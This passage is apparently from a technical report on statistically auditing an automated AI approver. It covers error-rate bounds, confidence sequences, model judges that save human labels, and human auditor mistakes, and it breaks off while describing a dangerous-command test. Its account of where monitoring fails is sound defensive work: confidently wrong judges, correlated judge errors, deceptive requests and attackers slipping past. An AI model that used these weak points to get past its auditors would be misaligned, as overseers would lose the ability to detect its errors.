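When n audits find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 80 audits, the bound is about 3.75%. To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 audits without an error. An approver whose true rate is 0.1% would get through that many audits without an error only about one time in twenty.

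The exact bound assumes that each audit gives a yes-or-no verdict, that every case in the class was equally likely to be drawn, and that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand. It is slightly conservative when the auditor draws without replacement, because the calculation doesn't account for how much of the class the auditor has checked.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact bound too wide in general and recommend the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, or a Bayesian interval. For 80 clean audits, the Wilson upper bound is 3.3%. But if the true error rate were just above 3.3%, about 7% of audits would find no errors and give a bound that was too low. Bowyer and colleagues judged the methods by their average performance over accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which is weak evidence of how they perform at error rates near zero. For an approver, the exact bound is the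 safer choice.

### From three classes to one total

To bound the total, the auditor bounds each class and adds the results. But each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 15%. Splitting the 5% three ways, with a 98.3% bound for each class, keeps the chance that the total bound is too low at 5% or less.

| Class | Audited | Found | Estimated false approvals | 95% bound, class alone | 98.3% bound, for adding up |
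|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 800 | 16 | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| Novel | 120 | 1 | 67 | 311 | 395 |
| Routine | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,308 | 4,490 |
| All approvals | 1,000 | 17 | 107 | | about 4,950 |

The auditor can therefore say only that there were probably no more than 4,950 false approvals, which is 46 times the estimate and 24 times the true number. The routine class accounts for nine-tenths of that bound, even though the auditor found no false approvals in that class.

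The bound on harm is much less extreme. With 100, 10 and 1 units of harm per false approval, the same three bounds add up to about 15,100 units, compared with an estimate of 4,670 and a true total of 4,890. Routine errors contribute only 4,490 units, 30% of the bound, because each one does little damage.

A larger routine sample lowers the bound on the error count. If the auditor checks 1,000 routine approvals and finds one error, as expected at the true rate, the bound for routine approvals falls from 4,490 to about 540, and the bound for the total falls to about 1,000. If the auditor checks 3,000 and finds three errors, the bound for the total falls to about 740.

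The first 920 extra routine labels are worth collecting because they lower the bound on harm to about 11,200 units. The next 2,000 lower it by only 260 units. Raising the novel sample from 120 to 600 would lower it by about 2,100 units if the auditor found the expected six errors.

If only harm matters, the auditor can do better by giving every unit of potential harm, rather than every approval, the same chance of selection. Accountants do this with dollars and call it monetary-unit sampling. The 100,000 approvals could have done 370,000 units of harm if all had been false. If the auditor sampled 1,000 of those units, the sample would be split among the classes as in the earlier audit that used only the harm values, and the auditor would find about 13 false approvals. If repeat draws are allowed, each draw is a yes-or-no trial whose chance of an error equals the share of potential harm that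 actually occurred. The exact bound then applies to the whole sample. It is 2.06%, or 7,600 units, half the bound from the three separate samples with the same number of labels.

### When errors come in degrees

The exact bound can't use the information that one false approval deleted a file and another deleted a disk. Hoeffding's bound can. It applies to independent measurements of any kind between 0 and 1, and its upper version is the sample average plus

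√(ln(1/α) / 2n),

where α is the permitted chance of failure, here 0.05. It assumes nothing else about how the values are distributed, and for that reason it is very loose when errors are rare. Its margin is the same whether the audit found no errors or half the cases wrong.

Phan and Learned-Miller (2026) prove in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* that for any valid bound, including Hoeffding's, there is a second bound that is at least as tight and ranks samples in the same order. This second bound usually has no simple formula, and finding it can take a lot of computation.

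An empirical Bernstein bound narrows the margin when the measurements vary little. A common form adds to the sample average

√(2V ln(2/α) / n) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. Like Hoeffding's bound, it assumes independent values in a known range. The first term is small when errors are rare. The second is the price of having estimated the variance, and in a small sample it is larger than everything else. The table compares the 95% upper bounds for the audit above, treating each error as complete.

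| Method | High-stakes (16 of 800) | Novel (1 of 120) | Routine (0 of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Exact binomial | 3.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.4% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| Hoeffding | 6.3% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| True rate | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |

Serfling tightened Hoeffding's bound in 1974 for draws without replacement, but the gain is small unless the auditor checks a large part of the population. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* that, using Serfling's bound, an expert would have to check 4,154 of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to estimate the share of wrong species labels to within two percentage points. The bell-curve interval would require 1,481 checks.

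Accountants use a different method for partial errors. In the early 1960s Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, developed with Frederick Stephan a bound that gives a sensible answer even when the sample contains no errors. It assumes that errors go in one direction and that none is larger than the recorded value of the item. The auditor expresses each error as a fraction of that value, called its taint, and sorts the taints from largest to smallest. If p(j) is the exact upper bound for a sample with j errors, the Stringer bound is

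p(0) + [p(1) − p(0)] × largest taint + [p(2) − p(1)] × second largest taint + …

The first term covers errors that the sample may have missed. Each error found adds to the bound in proportion to its taint. In the novel class, p(0) is 2.5% and p(1) is 3.9%. If the one novel error did half the harm it could have done, the bound is 2.5% plus half of the 1.4-point difference, or 3.2% of the class's potential harm. When every error did all the harm it could have done, the Stringer bound is the same as the exact one.

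Simulations have generally found the Stringer bound to be at least as reliable as stated, but often far too high, which can lead auditors to look for problems that don't exist. Bickel (1992) proved a minimum confidence level for the bound under certain conditions on the taints, but in samples of any useful size that minimum is much lower than the stated confidence. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, report that in large samples the bound is at least as reliable as stated for any confidence level above 50%, and that it can be arbitrarily overcautious. They also report a case in which it falls short of its stated confidence.

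The "all or nothing" method, an alternative to the Stringer bound, randomly counts each taint as either a complete error or no error. The probability of counting it as a complete error equals the taint, so an error with a taint of 0.3 has a 30% chance. The auditor then applies the exact bound. Randomizing the taints discards information, but Pap and van Zuijlen show that the result is valid for samples of any size, and that in large samples its true reliability is closer to the stated level than the Stringer bound's.

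### Why stopping at a good moment spoils the bound

All these bounds require the auditor to fix the sample size beforehand, and auditors are often tempted not to. Suppose exactly 1% of the novel approvals were false, and an auditor wants to report that the rate is below 1%. The 95% exact bound drops below 1% if the auditor finds no errors in 299 audits, at most one in 473, two in 628, three in 773 or four in 913. If the auditor chooses one of these sizes in advance, the audit has a 5% chance of wrongly putting the rate below 1%.

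An auditor who checks the bound at each of these points and stops as soon as it is below 1% has five chances to get a low bound by luck. The probability of a wrong report is 5% at the first look, nearly 8% by the second and about 12% by the fifth, and it keeps growing with each further look. Labelling a few more cases whenever the result is disappointing has the same effect, even if the auditor means well.

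A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that lets the auditor check the result every time and stop for any reason, including a good result. All the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain the true value at once with at least 95% probability, so the guarantee holds for whichever interval comes last. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to decide when a hand count of ballots can stop.

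### Confidence sequences by betting

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) introduced a way to build these sequences from imaginary bets, but covered only simple averages and uniform samples. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to samples drawn with unequal probabilities and to items of unequal value, which an audit of an approver needs.

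They consider a fixed list of N transactions. Let w(i) be transaction i's share of the total recorded value, and f(i) the fraction of it that is misstated, which the auditor learns only by checking. The target is the misstated share of the whole, m* = Σ w(i) f(i). For an approver, w(i) would be approval i's share of the potential harm, and f(i) would be 1 if the approval was false and 0 if it was right. The audit then goes as follows:

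1. Before draw t, the auditor gives every unaudited item i a probability qₜ(i), draws one item and checks it. The weighted observation is Zₜ = f(i) w(i) / qₜ(i) for the item drawn. As with the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, dividing by the probability makes its average correct. Here that average is the misstated share among the items not yet audited.
2. For each candidate value m between 0 and 1, the auditor subtracts the misstatement found in earlier draws. The remainder, μₜ(m), is the misstatement still to be found if m is the true total.
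3. The auditor plays a separate betting game against each m, starting with a wealth of 1. After each draw, the wealth becomes Wₜ(m) = Wₜ₋₁(m) × [1 + λₜ(m)(Zₜ − μₜ(m))]. The stake λₜ(m) has to be set before the verdict is known and be small enough that the wealth can't go below zero. A positive stake wins if the audit finds more misstatement than m implies, and a negative one wins if it finds less.
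4. If m is the true value, Zₜ − μₜ(m) averages zero, so the game is fair and no strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality says that the wealth in such a game has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.
5. The auditor rules out every m whose wealth has reached 1/δ. The values not yet ruled out form the confidence sequence, which the computer finds by trying a fine grid of values.

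By Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped on reaching 20 would end with more than 1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. This limit covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check the results at any time.

Suppose an auditor samples routine approvals uniformly and bets that the error rate is below m. The largest stake allowed multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m) after each correct approval. After n correct approvals, the wealth is 1/(1 − m)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. The value of m that solves this equation is the earlier exact bound for zero errors, which is 3.7% after 80 audits. At this stake, though, the first false approval would reduce the wealth to zero and end the game. With half the stake, a false approval only halves the wealth,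 but 80 clean audits give a looser bound of 7.1%.

Shekhar and colleagues set each stake from the results so far. They divide the sum of past payoffs, Zₜ − μₜ(m), by the sum of their squares, and scale the result to keep the wealth positive. This approximates the Kelly rule from gambling, which maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. They also add bounds that are certain to hold, because the total misstatement is at least what the auditor has already found, and at most that amount plus the whole value of the unaudited items.

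The method also works if auditors check cases in batches. If the company corrects each error as the auditors find it, subtracting the corrected amounts from both ends of the interval gives a valid interval for the remaining misstatement.

### Choosing what to audit

The guarantee holds for any sampling probabilities fixed before each draw, but some narrow the interval faster than others. Shekhar and colleagues show that the ideal probability is proportional to the misstated amount, w(i) f(i), because every observation would then be the same and the variance would be zero. Those amounts are unknown before the audit, so they propose two substitutes: sampling in proportion to recorded value, or in proportion to recorded value multiplied by a risk score S(i) that predicts f(i).

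The second rule works well only when the auditor knows in advance how far f(i) can differ from the score. If the auditor drew a false approval with a very low score, the weighted observation would be very large. The stakes have to be small enough to allow for that possibility, which makes the intervals wide.

A control variate is a safer way to use the score. After each draw, the auditor takes the drawn item's score and subtracts the average score expected under the sampling rule. This difference averages zero, so adding any multiple of it to Zₜ leaves the average unchanged. If the score predicts errors, the right multiple cancels some of the noise. The auditor chooses the multiple using earlier draws, and it shrinks towards zero when the score is useless, so a bad score does little harm.

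Shekhar and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated accounts containing large and small items. The large items were typically 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. In half the set-ups, the large items were 40% to 50% misstated and the small ones 0.1% to 1%. The other half swapped these fractions. Each audit stopped when its 95% interval was 0.05 wide, and they recorded the stopping times in 500 trials.

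Sampling by value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four set-ups. Uniform sampling came close when there were many large items and did badly when there were few. Without the bounds that don't rely on probability, uniform sampling required checking every item before stopping.

When the risk score was always within 10% of the true misstated fraction, sampling by value times score did even better. To test the control variate, the researchers used 200 items, 40 of them large, and made the score a mixture of the true fraction and random noise. When the true fraction made up 90% of the mixture, the audits needed far fewer checks. Over 250 trials at each of nine mixtures, the reduction in checks shrank steadily as the noise increased. A test with house prices as the recorded values gave the same ranking of methods, although a computer model had generated the "true" misstatements.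 The betting intervals were also narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein confidence sequences in every simulation that compared them.

These conditions are easier than those in an audit of an automated approver. The lists were short, and every simulated item was at least slightly misstated, so each check found an error. An auditor of routine approvals sees hundreds of correct ones in a row and then, perhaps, an error. The simulations support sampling by value when values are very unequal, but they don't show how many labels it would take to bound an error rate of 0.1%.

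### Later extensions and remaining limits

Lin and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no errors, which are closer to the errors an approver makes. Their version, ATLAS, splits the records into groups by label and source, predicts each group's error rate from the audits so far, and uses the predictions to choose the next record to audit and as a control variate. It reserves part of the sampling probability for a uniform draw, so no record becomes nearly impossible to select.

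On the Kenyan records, ATLAS typically needed 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The same intervals with uniform sampling needed 814 checks. Shekhar and colleagues' control-variate method, also with uniform sampling, needed 2,016, and sampling in proportion to the predicted chance of an error needed more than 5,000. Most of the improvement therefore came from better predictions and intervals, and a smaller part came from choosing which records to check. The poor result for sampling by predicted error fits the problem with low scores described above.

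The ranking was different on a set of labelled news text. The control-variate method typically needed 233 checks there and ATLAS 281, but a quarter of the control-variate audits failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks. A margin of two percentage points is far too wide for an approver that is wrong 0.2% of the time.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from a closed list to a stream of items that language models have already judged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies betting to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks. It points out that a Hoeffding-type sequence widens in proportion to the largest possible weight, even if no observation comes near it, whereas the width of a betting sequence depends more on the observed variation.

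All these methods need a known limit on the size of each error. Shekhar and colleagues assume that a transaction can't be misstated by more than its recorded value, which is reasonable for a sale that may not have brought in the money but harder to defend for a software command. If the auditor assumes that a routine approval can do at most 1 unit of harm, and one of them deletes a database worth 1,000 units, the calculated bound on harm doesn't hold. The auditor can set higher limits, which widens the intervals, or bound only the number of false approvals.

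The auditor must also know every selection probability, and those probabilities can't be too small. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds confidence sequences for systems that an AI model evaluates and people sometimes check. It uses the minimum audit probability to limit the size of the weighted observations, so a lower minimum widens the interval.

Finally, the list of items has to stay fixed during the audit. A closed month of an approver's log meets this condition, and the resulting bound applies only to that month. Gao and colleagues instead assume that new items keep coming from an unchanging source. If a developer updates the approver during the audit, or an attacker finds a new way past the approver, that assumption no longer holds and the auditor has to start a new sequence.

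## Simulated audits that use model predictions to save human labels

Besides sampling unequally, an auditor can have an AI model judge every decision in the log and use a random sample of human labels to correct for the model's mistakes. Several research groups have used simulations to test how many human labels this saves. Most of the simulations estimate how often a language model is right or how common an opinion is, and these rates are much higher than an approver's error rate.

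### How a simulated audit works

The researchers start with data in which they know every true label, such as exam questions with an answer key. They hide the labels, let the audit method reveal a few hundred, and compute an estimate and an interval. Then they hide the labels again and repeat the audit with new random draws. Choi and colleagues' comparison of ways to divide 200 labels, described earlier, was this kind of simulation.

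Because the researchers know the true value, they can check whether the estimates are right on average, how often the intervals contain that value (called coverage), and how many labels each method needs for a given precision. The number of repetitions limits how small a problem they can detect. With 500 repetitions, the measured coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a method whose true coverage is 94% would be hard to distinguish from one that achieves 95%.

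Simulations also leave out some of the hardest parts of a real audit. Their data contain only kinds of error that somebody has already recognised and labelled. They usually draw from a fixed collection, so no attacker or software update changes the error rate partway through. They also treat the hidden labels as the truth, so the simulated auditor never makes a mistake.

### Adding predictions to the estimate

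Let fᵢ be a model's prediction for approval i, either a yes-or-no verdict or a probability that the approval is false. As before, yᵢ is the human verdict, πᵢ the inclusion probability and N the number of approvals. The estimated false-approval rate is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ,

where the first sum covers all approvals and the second only the audited ones. The first term is the average prediction. The second uses inverse-probability weighting to estimate how far that average is from the truth.

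Suppose a model judge, an AI model that evaluates another system's decisions, reads all 100,000 approvals in the running example. It flags 140 of the 210 false approvals and wrongly flags 1,000 good ones, for 1,140 flags. A uniform audit of 1,000 approvals might find 10 wrong flags and one missed false approval. Each audited approval represents 100, so we subtract 1,000 wrong flags and add 100 missed false approvals, which gives an estimate of 1,140 − 1,000 + 100 = 240 false approvals.

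The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Over many possible samples, the second term averages (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ), so the predictions cancel and only the true rate remains. Gao and colleagues tested this by deliberately degrading simulated judges. They raised all the judges' scores, increased the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82, or made every judge misread the same 8% of cases. Their confidence sequences still contained the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires.

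A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise. If the auditor draws cases independently, the variance of the estimated count is Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ. This is the earlier formula with the human verdict replaced by the difference between the verdict and the prediction. The judge in the example is correct on 98.9% of approvals, but its 1,070 errors outnumber the approver's 210. Using the judge's raw verdicts as predictions therefore makes the variance about five times that of a plain uniform audit.

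The remedy is to give the flags less weight. Only 140 of the 1,140 flags are right, so the auditor should count each flag as about 0.12 of a false approval. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a general version that blends the prediction-based estimate with the plain one. The best blend is at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. If the model has judged very many cases, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the human ones.

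When errors are rare, ρ² is close to the share of false approvals that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are right. Here that is 0.67 × 0.12, or about 0.08, so using the judge saves about 8% of the labels. Even that saving assumes the auditor knows the right weight. A uniform sample of 1,000 contains only about 11 flagged approvals, of which one or two are false, too few to set the weight reliably.

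*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns the same variance formula into a planning rule. Suppose a study would need 200 human reviews without a model, and the model's ratings explain 70% of the variance in the human ones. Then 100 reviews are enough if the model rates 400 items, and 65 are enough if it rates 2,000. The number can't fall below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70), however many items the model rates. More model ratings hardly help if the model explains only 10% of the variance. In a study that would need 100 reviews without a model, going from 200 model ratings to 400 lowers the number of reviews needed from 95 to 92.

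The method has roots in several fields. In 2021 Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed active testing, which measures a model's error rate with few labels by choosing which cases to label. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, combines predictions for every case with human labels for a random few. Zrnic and Candès combined the two ideas in 2024 as active statistical inference, which sends people the cases where the predictor is least certain and weights their answers to account for that selection. The method's formula closely resembles one that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published in 1994 for studies with missing data.

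### When the model's uncertainty misdirects the audit

For the estimator with predictions, Neyman's allocation rule says the audit probability should be proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error, yᵢ − fᵢ. Nobody knows that size in advance, so active statistical inference uses the model's own uncertainty instead. This works badly when the model is confidently wrong, because its mistakes get tiny audit probabilities and enormous weights.

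Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed how poor uncertainty estimates can make an audit less efficient, using a Pew survey taken after the 2020 American presidential election. The audit estimated the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A small neural network predicted each person's answer from demographic data, and the audit favoured people for whom the prediction was close to 50%. The researchers deliberately trained the network on few examples, so its uncertainty was unreliable. Over 500 trials, auditing by uncertainty gave a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and the results varied much more from trial to trial. The 90% intervals still had the intended coverage but were wider than necessary.

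They fix this by mixing the two sampling rules. Each case's sampling probability is proportional to its uncertainty-based probability to the power 1 − r, times its uniform probability to the power r, so r = 0 gives uncertainty-based sampling and r = 1 gives uniform sampling. The auditor labels an initial batch, uses it to estimate how large the predictor's mistakes are, and picks the r with the lowest estimated variance. Because the estimates of those mistakes may be wrong, the auditor computes the variance under the worst estimation error within a set limit. This moves r towards 1 when there are few initial labels, and r falls as labels accumulate.

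On the survey, the mixture did better than either of the sampling methods it combines. Li and colleagues found similar results on census data and on three collections of text labelled by GPT-4o. In the text tasks, the audit probabilities came from GPT-4o's stated confidence, and sampling directly according to it often gave very wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The mixture is guaranteed to be no worse than uniform sampling only for large samples, and the result depends on how much error the auditor allows for in the mistake estimates.

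For an approver, averaging the model-based audit probability with the uniform rate is simpler than mixing them by powers and may be safer, because it guarantees every case a minimum chance of an audit. Suppose the model's uncertainty gives a dangerous approval an audit probability of 1 in 100,000, and the uniform rate is 1 in 100. Mixing by powers with r = 0.5 raises the probability to roughly 1 in 3,000, before the rescaling that keeps the total number of audits fixed, while averaging raises it to about 1 in 200. Li and colleagues prefer powers because they gave narrower intervals on the survey.

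### How many labels the newer methods save

Gao and colleagues use a statistical model to predict what a human would say about each case and how unpredictable that human verdict is. The model takes the verdicts of several cheap model judges as input and learns from the audits so far. Their method uses these estimates, rather than the judges' stated uncertainty, to audit the unpredictable cases more often, while keeping every case's chance of being audited above a minimum. It builds a confidence sequence from the results.

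One test used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same choice as the person. The true figure was 62%. To get an interval 10 percentage points wide, the new method needed about 870 human labels on average. The best rival, Li and colleagues' mixture with a confidence sequence added, needed about 1,100. The figures were 483 and 566 for news articles labelled by political leaning, and 616 and 742 for headlines labelled as misinformation or not.

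Most of the savings came from using the predictions better rather than choosing better cases. When Gao and colleagues audited artificial data uniformly, their way of combining the judges' verdicts needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference. Choosing cases with their learned rule saved about another 10%. Focusing audits on cases where the judges were undecided did no better than uniform auditing, and focusing on cases where the judges disagreed with one another did clearly worse. The last result is a useful warning, because disagreement among judges is an obvious risk score for an organisation that has several models.

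Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) report the largest savings in these studies, in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They had data on whether 4,400 language models correctly answered more than 21,000 benchmark questions. From the older half of the models, they learned which questions the same models tend to get right. They then tested each of the 2,200 newer models one question at a time. After each answer, they updated their predictions of the model's remaining answers and used them to choose the next question. They repeated this 100 times for each model.

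With complete records for the older models, this gave four to five times the effective sample size of uniform sampling. On one set of 12,000 questions, 1,500 well-chosen questions were as informative as about 7,500 random ones. The advantage depended on the records, and the best gain was 1.32 times on a benchmark for which the method had no earlier results and could use only patterns from another benchmark. Wu and colleagues state that without any such information their method can't be expected to beat uniform sampling.

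The method saves runs of the tested model rather than human reviews, because the benchmark questions already have answer keys. An organisation could use it to test each new version of its approver on old requests that people have already judged. It could then find out with fewer runs whether the new version does better on those requests, but it would not learn the error rate on next month's requests.

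### What a judge no better than the approver can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even if the judge evaluates an unlimited number of cases.

When errors are rare, a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the approver can save at most about half of the labels. Suppose the approver made E false approvals, and the judge flags F approvals, of which a are really false. The judge has then missed E − a false approvals and wrongly flagged F − a correct ones, so it has made E + F − 2a mistakes. If E + F − 2a ≥ E, then a ≤ F/2, so at most half of the judge's flags are right. The share of labels saved is roughly the share of false approvals flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are right, and this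 product is at most one half.

The limit is hard to exceed when the approver is good. In the running example, the judge would have to be wrong about fewer than 210 of the 100,000 approvals. Kim's example, in which 65 reviews replaced 200, also requires a judge more accurate than the system under review, at least for yes-or-no verdicts, because otherwise the judge's ratings could explain no more than half of the variance. In experiments on two language-model benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

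They also show why an organisation can't rely only on a judge that usually agrees with people. If the judge's answers are treated as correct, a better system is marked wrong wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. For example, if an updated approver began refusing dangerous requests that the judge labels harmless, it would appear to have become worse.

The limit does not contradict the more optimistic simulations, because they differ from it in their assumptions:

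- Dorner and colleagues assume that the human labels come from a uniform random sample. Gao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all choose some cases more often than others.
- The limit is about one judge's verdicts. Wu and colleagues' predictions come from thousands of earlier test results on the same questions.
- The limit compares a method that uses predictions with human labels alone. The saving from 1,100 to 870 labels is relative to another method that already used predictions.

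The first difference matters most for approvers. In the running example, the judge's verdicts save only 8% of the labels in a uniform audit. If the auditor treats the flagged and unflagged approvals as two strata and divides the labels by Neyman's rule, about 125 of 1,000 labels go to flagged approvals and 875 to the rest. The standard error of the estimated count then falls from 145 to 95, so the audit needs 57% fewer labels than a uniform one for the same precision. A judge that is much less accurate than the approver can therefore save more than half of the labels if the auditor uses its verdicts to decide which approvals to sample more heavily.

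Choi and colleagues got a much less favourable result with a different estimator. They had each of eight language models judge the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. Their method uses human labels to measure how often the judge accepts right answers (s) and wrong answers (w). If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, the corrected estimate of the judged model's accuracy is (q − w) / (s − w). On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the method needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it didn't need fewer labels for any pair.

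High accuracy did not guarantee that a judge was useful. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as doing without it. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%. When Choi and colleagues included the price of running the judges, the six useful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

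These results are evidence against this way of using a judge more than against judges in general. In the running example, the same formula would require about 11 times as many labels as a plain audit. It subtracts about 1,000 wrong flags from 1,140, so misjudging the rate of wrong flags by a tenth changes the estimate by about 150 false approvals. It also requires confirmed false approvals to measure the judge on, and finding those is the hard part of the audit. Directly estimating the share of false approvals among flagged and unflagged cases avoids both problems.

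Adding more judges doesn't help much, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models classify sentences and short stories that many people had also labeled. By one measure, the models' errors were so correlated that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

### Why random audits can't fade to zero

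An organisation that has checked its judge for a year may want to stop auditing the cases that the judge rates as safe. Websites that rank language models by asking people to compare two answers have a similar incentive, because they can save money or please their users by showing some pairs of models more often than others. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied such websites in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. A good model judge reduces how much random choice of pairs the ranking requires, and their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in experiments on artificial data.

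Sargent and colleagues also proved that unless the judge is perfect, the share of randomly chosen comparisons can't shrink to zero. The proof covers well-behaved estimators whose error falls at the usual rate, halving when the amount of data quadruples. A likely reason is that each mistake by the judge contributes (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ to the variance formula above, and this term grows without limit as the audit probability approaches zero. The result doesn't require a large random share, and in an approver's log the share could be small for routine requests.

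A second reason to keep auditing is that a judge's error rates can change greatly from one set of cases to another. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model judges to look for wrong labels in collections of test images. In some of the sources that make up the ImageNet-Hard collection, the judges together found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had found. In another collection, ImageNet-A, they found almost none. Correcting the judges' counts with error rates borrowed from four other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while error rates measured against the human labels gave 48%.

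The requests an approver receives also change whenever a new tool, customer or attack appears. If the organisation has stopped auditing by then, it will keep correcting the judge's results using error rates that no longer apply.

### From common errors to rare ones

The true values in Gao and colleagues' three tests on real data were 62%, 52% and 55%, and GPT-5.5's accuracy in Choi and colleagues' main simulation was 80.5%. An approver that is wrong once in 476 approvals has an error rate of about 0.2%, which is much closer to zero. The table shows how results change as errors become rarer for the judge from the running example, which flags two thirds of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones. The last two columns give the number of labels needed, as a share of what a plain uniform audit would need for the same precision.

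| Share of decisions that are wrong | Share of flags that are right | Uniform audit plus predictions | Audit divided by the judge's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 52% | 43% |
| 20% | 94% | 43% | 43% |
| 1% | 40% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.21% | 12% | 92% | 43% |

When errors are common, adding the judge's predictions to a uniform sample brings most of the benefit, so also using the judge to choose cases makes little difference. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the choice of cases saved only about 10%. When errors are rare, most flags are wrong and the predictions add little to a uniform sample, but the flags remain just as useful for choosing which cases to audit.

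The last column is constant because the error rate cancels out. In each stratum, the size multiplied by the standard deviation equals the square root of the number of wrong decisions times the number of right ones. If the judge flags a share c of wrong decisions and a share b of right ones, the best division needs

[√(cb) + √((1 − c)(1 − b))]²

times as many labels as a uniform audit, whatever the error rate. Earlier, an audit needed about 7,000 uniform labels to estimate the false-approval rate to within half its value. With this judge's flags, about 3,000 would be enough. By comparison, the best division among the high-stakes, novel and routine classes saved only about a quarter of the labels for the plain rate.

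The calculation assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same as errors become rarer, which is doubtful. The few bad requests that a good approver lets through are likely to be deceptive, and a judge built on a similar model may well miss them too. Missed errors also limit the savings. A judge that misses a third of the false approvals can't reduce the labels by more than about two thirds, even if it never flags a correct approval, because finding the missed ones still requires searching nearly all the approvals.

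The reported coverage carries over less well than the reported savings. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use bell-curve intervals, which worked in their simulations because nearly every sample contained plenty of both right and wrong answers. In the running example, each audit checks 875 unflagged approvals, and 54% of audits would find none of the 70 missed errors in that stratum. The stratum's estimated variance would then be zero, and in more than a quarter of all audits the usual 95% interval would end below the true count of 210.

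Some intervals hold for any sample size, but they can be very wide. Wu and colleagues calculated that a simple one for their method, with 1,200 labels, would extend 1.57 on either side of the estimated accuracy, even though accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. For an approver, the auditor can apply the exact bound to flagged and unflagged approvals separately. If none of the 875 audited unflagged approvals proves false, the 95% bound for that stratum alone is still about 340 false approvals that the judge missed.

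## Experiments on how often human auditors are themselves wrong

All the estimates so far treat the audit label as correct, but auditors sometimes accept wrong approvals and reject correct ones. Experiments on programmers, radiologists and airport screeners suggest that people miss many errors when errors are rare, often while feeling confident, and that they agree too readily with a machine when they can see its answer.

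### Stopping a dangerous command in the middle of a task

The largest test of people doing an approver's job comes from Anthropic, which makes an automated approver. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, which a research vendor ran in a coding environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

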